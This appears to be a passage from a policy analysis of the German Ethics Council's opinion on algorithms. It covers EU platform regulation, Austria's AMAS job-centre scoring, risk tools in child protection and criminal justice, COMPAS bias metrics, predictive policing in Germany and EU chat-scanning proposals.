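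Access to data has also come slowly. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* reports that rules giving researchers access to non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. Days earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta did not give researchers adequate access even to public data. In December 2025, it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly because researchers could not properly use X's advertising archive (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to comply (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*).

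Outsiders cannot easily check the regulator either. The Commission does not publish the legal records behind its investigations, and the X decision became public only when a US House committee released it, according to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*.

In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image is shown more and more of them. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

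The Commission's case starts from the same business model that the Council describes, but it is about users' mental health rather than public debate. A separate investigation into election-related risks at TikTok was still open in early 2026, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

### Political adverts and control over the feed

The Council objects to the invasive use of people's data rather than to advertising as such, and does not ask for a ban on personalised advertising. It wants more research into how this business model affects public debate, and better laws on online marketing and data trading. General privacy law applies to data trading, but no EU law regulates it specifically to protect public debate.

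On political adverts, the Council pointed to a proposed EU regulation, which became law in 2024 and has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires every political advert to carry a label and show who paid for it. Online, advertisers may target people only with data collected from those people and with their explicit, separate consent. They may not target political adverts by profiling people based on sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions.

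Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. This removed most paid microtargeting from their services, but it also illustrates the Council's warning that such rules could restrict political communication too much. A new party with few followers can no longer buy ads on these platforms, so it depends more on unpaid posts, whose reach is determined by the platforms' ranking.

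To give users more control, the Council also recommends that platforms offer content without personalised curation, a choice of ranking criteria and a setting that shows opposing views, all easy to find. In this recommendation, the Council does not mention that the DSA already required the largest platforms to offer one feed without profiling. That feed can be hard to find and keep. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep this choice instead of returning them to the profiled feed.

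The law does not require platforms to offer a setting that shows users opposing views. Such a setting could backfire if the platform chose the other side's angriest posts, and the Council sets no standard for choosing posts. The law also does not require the prompts that the Council proposes showing people before they share something, such as one asking whether they have read the article. Prompts are a modest measure, but they leave the decision with the user and delete nothing.

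### Should news feeds follow media law?

The Council's members agreed that companies with near-monopoly power over how facts reach the public should have legal duties to protect pluralism and minorities and prevent discrimination. Only some members wanted to go further and extend media-law rules on plurality, neutrality and objectivity to all platform news services that resemble those of traditional media. The recommendation does not give the number of members on each side or the reasons of those who did not support the extension.

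The case for extending the rules is that Facebook's news feed can serve much the same function as a news broadcast. If a broadcaster with a large audience has public duties, a company that selects news for millions of people arguably should too. The Deutscher Ethikrat adds that a legal framework could protect free expression better than standards a private company writes for itself.

There are good reasons not to hold platforms to a broadcaster's duty of neutrality. Platforms arrange millions of posts that other people wrote, whereas a broadcaster chooses a limited programme and answers for it. Neutrality is also hard to define when every user sees a different feed. If a platform shows conservative news to conservatives and left-wing news to left-wingers in equal amounts, it is balanced overall but not for any single user. A regulator would have to decide which kind of balance counts, and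 a government could abuse the power to define objectivity. The narrower duties that all members supported are easier to defend.

Two existing laws are closer to these narrower duties, and neither requires a balanced feed. Since 2020 Germany's State Media Treaty has banned large intermediaries from unfairly discriminating against journalistic content. Since August 2025 the European Media Freedom Act has generally required the largest platforms to give recognised media a reason and 24 hours to reply before restricting their content under the platform's own rules.

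German institutions have kept working on these questions, though with little sign that they were responding to the Council. The state media authorities, die medienanstalten, published *Gutachten Plattformverantwortung 2026*, an expert opinion on platform responsibility that covers the Media Freedom Act. The Deutscher Ethikrat (2024) held an online event in June 2024 on AI-generated images and their political effects in an election year.

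### A public alternative

The Council suggests considering a public European communication infrastructure that would operate alongside the private platforms and have no commercial interest in keeping people online. It would not be another channel for public broadcasters, and a public foundation could run it to keep it independent of the state. The Council hopes it would also push private companies to treat democratic debate better.

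No European platform on this model appears to exist in late 2026, and there is no sign of dedicated funding for one. The EU's data protection supervisor ran two small social media services for EU institutions, EU Voice and EU Video, but closed them in May 2024 after finding no other institution to take them over. The German broadcaster ZDF works with foreign public broadcasters on the Public Spaces Incubator, which develops tools for better online discussion. These tools could improve the comments under news stories, but they do not provide an alternative to Facebook.

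Besides needing money, a public service could fail to attract users even if it were well designed, because people join a network when their friends are there. It would also need its own rules for ranking and deleting posts, and would face the same disputes about neutrality and overblocking, even if a foundation kept ministers out of those decisions.

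## Public administration, social services and the police

In public administration, the Council mainly worries that software formally limited to advising will end up making the decisions, as it did in the invented example of the housing office. A jobseeker cannot switch to another job centre the way a user who dislikes a platform's feed can close the app.

Officials follow software scores partly out of habit, but the Deutscher Ethikrat adds that such software also makes it harder to disagree. Officials keep the final say, but to depart from a score they must research the case, write down their reasons and perhaps defend them before a superior or a court, which takes time and some courage. If they agree with the score, they can move on to the next file. The Council also admits that officials work by habit in offices without software, and that a good system can interrupt rigid routines by flagging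 an unusual case in time.

German offices used few such systems in 2023, so the Council took most of its examples from abroad.

### Austria's job-centre algorithm

The Austrian employment service, AMS, began developing its Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) in 2016. The system calculated how likely a jobseeker was to work a certain number of days within a set period. According to Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the inputs included age group, gender, education, health problems, care duties, career history and the regional job market. They did not include motivation, debts, addiction or housing. AMAS then sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects.

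Most of the support was to go to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the low group could still get 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training. An advisor could move someone to another group but, the Council says, had to record and justify the change.

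The Council objects to the purpose of AMAS as well as its effect on staff. Citing a study from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, it says the system served a restrictive fiscal policy rather than the needs of each jobseeker. A limited budget does the most good where training changes the outcome, and people with high prospects often find work anyway, so the employment service had a reason to target its spending. But AMAS predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work without estimating how much a course would improve them. A forecast that employers rarely hire people with health problems could equally be a reason to spend more on them.

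Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, effective January 2021. It found that the system lacked a sufficient legal basis and breached Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, but Austria's Supreme Administrative Court annulled that judgment in December 2023. Earlier that month, the European Court of Justice had ruled in a case about credit scores that a score can itself count as an automated decision if it plays a decisive role in a later decision.

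On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service. It found that advisors interviewed every jobseeker first, were trained to judge prospects themselves, and were allowed or even required to depart from the score. Offices monitored how often advisors changed it, so that managers could intervene if someone accepted every result. The court saw no sign that advisors would treat the score as decisive despite these rules, PPC Land reports.

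The Council's account of AMAS leaves out this kind of monitoring, which is a safeguard. But the court relied heavily on instructions and controls, whereas the Council worries about what people do after months of routine. Advisors used AMAS only in a voluntary pilot that began at the end of 2018, so nobody could observe how compulsory nationwide use would affect their habits.

The employment service won the case too late to use AMAS. It had deleted the data and development work, worth around 2.5 million euros, in autumn 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project. The Council's 2023 text nevertheless describes AMAS in the present tense. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says the ruling supports continued use of the tool, although the tool no longer exists.

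### Justifying agreement instead of disagreement

In its second recommendation for administration, the Council calls for technical and organisational precautions that make it harder for officials to follow software without checking its output. It suggests examining whether to reverse the AMAS rule, so that officials would have to justify following the software's recommendations rather than departing from them.

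Suppose an official handles 100 cases and agrees with the system in 90 of them. The official would write 10 justifications under AMAS-style rules and 90 under the reversed rule. At ten minutes each, the writing would take 15 hours instead of less than two. The office would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save, and officials might have less time to talk with clients.

The writing might not even prompt much thought, since by the third day the official will probably have a sentence such as "The score matches my impression from the interview" ready to paste into each file. The reversed rule also gives officials a reason to disagree with the score in doubtful cases, because disagreeing saves them the ten minutes that they would save by agreeing under AMAS-style rules.

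The Council itself cites many studies in which statistical forecasts were more accurate than the intuition of experienced staff. If those studies apply to the system in question, a rule that encourages officials to depart from its forecasts will make some decisions worse. The Council suggests that officials could justify agreeing with the software by pointing to their own intuitive forecast or one discussed with colleagues. But because the studies found intuition less accurate, it is a poor check on the software's calculation, although it can catch a fact the software never received, such as an eviction last week.

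The Council asks only for an examination of whether officials should have to justify agreeing with the system, which is about as much as the evidence supports. A narrower rule looks more promising, under which officials would have to justify agreement only when a decision takes something important away from a person, and a supervisor would check a random sample of the other cases. The justification would need to name a fact from the file that the system did not use.

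### Children at risk and people on probation

Child protection is a strong case for better forecasts, because authorities can harm a child either by leaving them in a violent home, where they may be seriously injured, or by removing them unnecessarily, which cuts their everyday ties to family and friends.

Dutch researchers tested a Californian risk tool with 20 items, ten for neglect and ten for abuse. The items include insecure housing, parents' addiction and earlier incidents. Studies found that the tool detected danger early with considerable accuracy. The Council reports much worse findings on a New Zealand model and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, where flawed input data made the results imprecise or even discriminatory.

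One likely reason for the difference is that caseworkers fill in the Californian questionnaire about a family they are dealing with, whereas the other two tools rely largely on government records. These records contain more about families who depend on public services. The Council is especially doubtful about predictors such as receiving welfare, being a single parent or having had earlier contact with child protection, since that contact may have begun with a malicious report.

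Algorithmic bias is systematic error in a system's output that disadvantages some groups of people. Removing gender or religion from the data doesn't reliably prevent it, because software can often infer them from an address, hobbies or shopping habits. But the Council points out that data can also expose old injustices that nobody had measured before.

Its best-known example is COMPAS, which American courts, prisons and probation services use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The program combines 137 items into a rating of low, medium or high risk. According to the Council, it more often overestimated the risk for Black people and more often underestimated it for white people.

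The maker of COMPAS replied that a high score meant roughly the same risk whatever a person's race. Both sides can be right, as an invented example shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, reoffend | 35 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| Rated low risk | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, reoffend | 5 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 15 of 60 (25%) | 6 of 78 (8%) |

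A given rating corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but people in group A who will never reoffend are three times as likely to be rated high-risk as those in the other group. This is because more people in group A reoffend, or are at least recorded as reoffending. When recorded rates differ, an imperfect tool generally cannot give its ratings the same meaning in both groups and also wrongly rate the same share of harmless people as dangerous in each. The Council wants binding criteria on bias but doesn't choose between these two measures, so a legislator would have to.

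Switzerland uses screening software earlier in the process to sort offenders into three risk groups. Low-risk offenders need no further forecast, those with a raised risk get a short review by a caseworker, and a psychologist with forensic training examines the high-risk cases. The software therefore mainly determines how much human attention a case gets. Its weak point is the low-risk group, because no one is assigned to check those cases for mistakes.

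The Council also fears that risk scores could change the purpose of probation. Officers who see mainly information about risk may add more checks and spend less time helping people find work, even though their primary task is to help people return to society.

### The other rules for public offices

The first recommendation is that the more a decision affects a person's legal position, the more individual review it must get. A program could probably calculate a parking fee without much supervision, but a decision to remove a child from their family needs close attention to that family. The Council bases this on German law, which does not allow the state to trade away a person's basic rights for a larger total benefit. Officials therefore have to weigh rights and reasons, and the Council thinks only humans can do this.

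The eighth recommendation protects joint assessment in social services. Client and caseworker are supposed to work out together what help the client needs, partly because taking part helps clients see what they can do for themselves. Software must not replace this conversation with a coarse category, and cost savings and risk reduction must not take priority over the client's needs. The recommendation clearly applies to AMAS, which sorts people into three groups.

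Because the state is bound by fundamental rights, the German Ethics Council demands a high standard of transparency. It wants binding criteria for accuracy and bias, documentation of methods, and staff who know a system's limits. It also calls for a critical review of how authorities buy software. A city that signs a contract without the right to inspect the program may later be unable to explain its decisions.

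People must also be able to inspect and object to decisions as effectively as before. An applicant who doesn't know she has been scored can hardly challenge her score. Individual objections also do little about an error that affects thousands of people. The Council cites Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which unlawfully imposed debts on vulnerable people. The Council says that new procedures and institutions may be necessary, but does not propose any.

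The AI Act, which came later, requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems. It also lets people demand an explanation of the part such a system played in a decision that significantly affects them. The Council's remaining general recommendation is to hold a public debate about whether an office needs a technical solution at all.

### Predicting places and people

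Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crimes will occur or who may commit them. German police had mainly used it to forecast where crimes, especially burglaries, would occur. Programs such as PRECOBS are based on the assumption that burglars often strike again soon and nearby, so police can send patrols to the area after a burglary. SKALA, in North Rhine-Westphalia, also draws on theories of how burglars choose targets, including how they consider the value of what they expect to steal.

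Person-based prediction focuses on individuals. Since 2017 the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) has used RADAR-iTE to rate the danger posed by people from the militant Salafist scene. The Council concedes that the two methods are hard to separate, because data about places and times often point to a particular person as the likely offender.

The Council counts hessenDATA as person-based too. Police in Hesse have used this system since 2017. It runs on Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir, and combines police databases with telephone connection data, material from seized phones and information from social networks. DW reports that about 2,000 officers had access and that police arrested a suspected cash-machine bomber after the software placed one car near several crime scenes. In that case the software linked records of past crimes and did not forecast who would offend,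 so "prediction" is a loose description. Combining the data is itself intrusive, whether or not anyone calculates a risk score.

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on automated data analysis by the police on 16 February 2023, a month before the Ethics Council published its opinion. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2023) records that the court found Hesse's legal basis unconstitutional and declared the matching provision in Hamburg void. According to the headnotes in the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* (2023), an analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose personal data it uses. The seriousness of the interference depends partly on how the police obtained the data and partly on the analysis itself.

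The court did not ban the technology. Until Hesse changed its law, police could use the contested power only if concrete facts pointed to an especially serious crime and police had to expect similar crimes that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. They could not include data from bugged homes, hacked devices, phone taps or undercover officers. The detectives' association BDK read the judgment as confirming that police may use automated analysis against serious crime.

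### Is a call for balance enough?

The Council's ninth recommendation calls for wide public debate on predictive policing rather than a blanket verdict. The risks to privacy and equality should then be weighed carefully against the chance of much better protection. The Council sets one limit, that a state under the rule of law cannot prevent every offence. This limit follows from its concept of authorship, because people who could no longer choose to break the law would stop seeing themselves as responsible for keeping it.

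There is a good case for this restraint. A burglary map and a file on a suspected terrorist are so different that a single verdict would be wrong for one of them. Police may also stop an innocent person or miss an attacker, and both errors are serious. How much of each risk to accept is a political question for parliament, and an appointed ethics council has no mandate to answer it.

The objection to this test is that almost any police law can pass it. Ministers and critics can disagree about whether the government weighed the risks carefully, and the Council names no minimum level of suspicion, no excluded data and no role for a judge. The chapter describes the court's judgment, but the recommendation uses none of the court's criteria. *Self-imposed Algorithmic Thoughtlessness and the Automation of Crime Control* (2022), a legal study of person-based prediction, had already concluded that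 the technology hollows out constitutional guarantees. The Council could have rejected that conclusion and still given lawmakers a list of conditions. On this point, the court's judgment is a much better guide than the recommendation.

The court's ruling also became the common reference point. The DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), a resolution that Germany's data-protection authorities passed seven weeks after the opinion, urges police and intelligence services to respect the court's requirements. The civil-rights group GFF, which had helped bring the Hesse case, has further cases pending. Direct replies from such bodies to the Council's advice on administration are hard to find.

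### Police data analysis in 2026

By August 2026 police in several German states were using automated data analysis, and new bills would extend it to the BKA and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that the bills leave open how to prevent discrimination, keep humans in control and give people an effective legal remedy. The Council had asked for all three. A separate draft would add automated analysis and biometric searches to the code of criminal procedure without requiring a judge's approval. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, considers the draft's thresholds too low.

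The choice of data remains the main dispute. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, complain that lawmakers have made little use of the court's guidance, although leaving out whole databases would be a simple way to reduce the intrusion. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, goes further, arguing that permanently pooling data about suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders is unconstitutional even before anyone runs a search, because the laws set no time limits or thresholds for storage.

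Herbert Reul, interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, called it "insane" to forgo modern technology for preventing crime, but he also wants a European alternative to Palantir's American software, according to Schalamon (2026), in *Herbert Reul fordert europäische Alternative zu Palantir-Software*. Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, shares the concern about depending on the American product. In *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026), he also demands clear red lines and open systems that independent experts can check. Hesse may soon have to decide whether to renew its Palantir licence, which is due to expire in 2027, according to ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026).

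Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, a limit that the Council did not set. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban does not generally cover forecasts about places, and because of the word "solely" it may not cover systems that also use other evidence. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that analysis tools like those in the German debate usually count as high-risk. The EU has postponed the main duties for such systems.

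### Scanning private chats

The Council's last policing example concerns private messages between people who are not under suspicion. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that could require providers to scan private communication. One aim was to detect grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them. Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner at the time, considered the draft disproportionate.

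The Council sets out the dispute without taking a clear side, and none of its nine recommendations mentions chat scanning. It does say that an AI detection is only an alert, which human experts must check before the platform informs the police. This check protects people from a false accusation but not from having strangers read their messages. If 100 of a million chats involved grooming, and the software caught 90 of them while wrongly flagging one per cent of the others, reviewers would read about 10,000 innocent conversations to find the 90.

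EU lawmakers have since moved away from general scanning. In November 2023 the European Parliament backed scanning orders aimed at specific suspects or groups and wanted to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their version of the law but would let companies keep scanning voluntarily.
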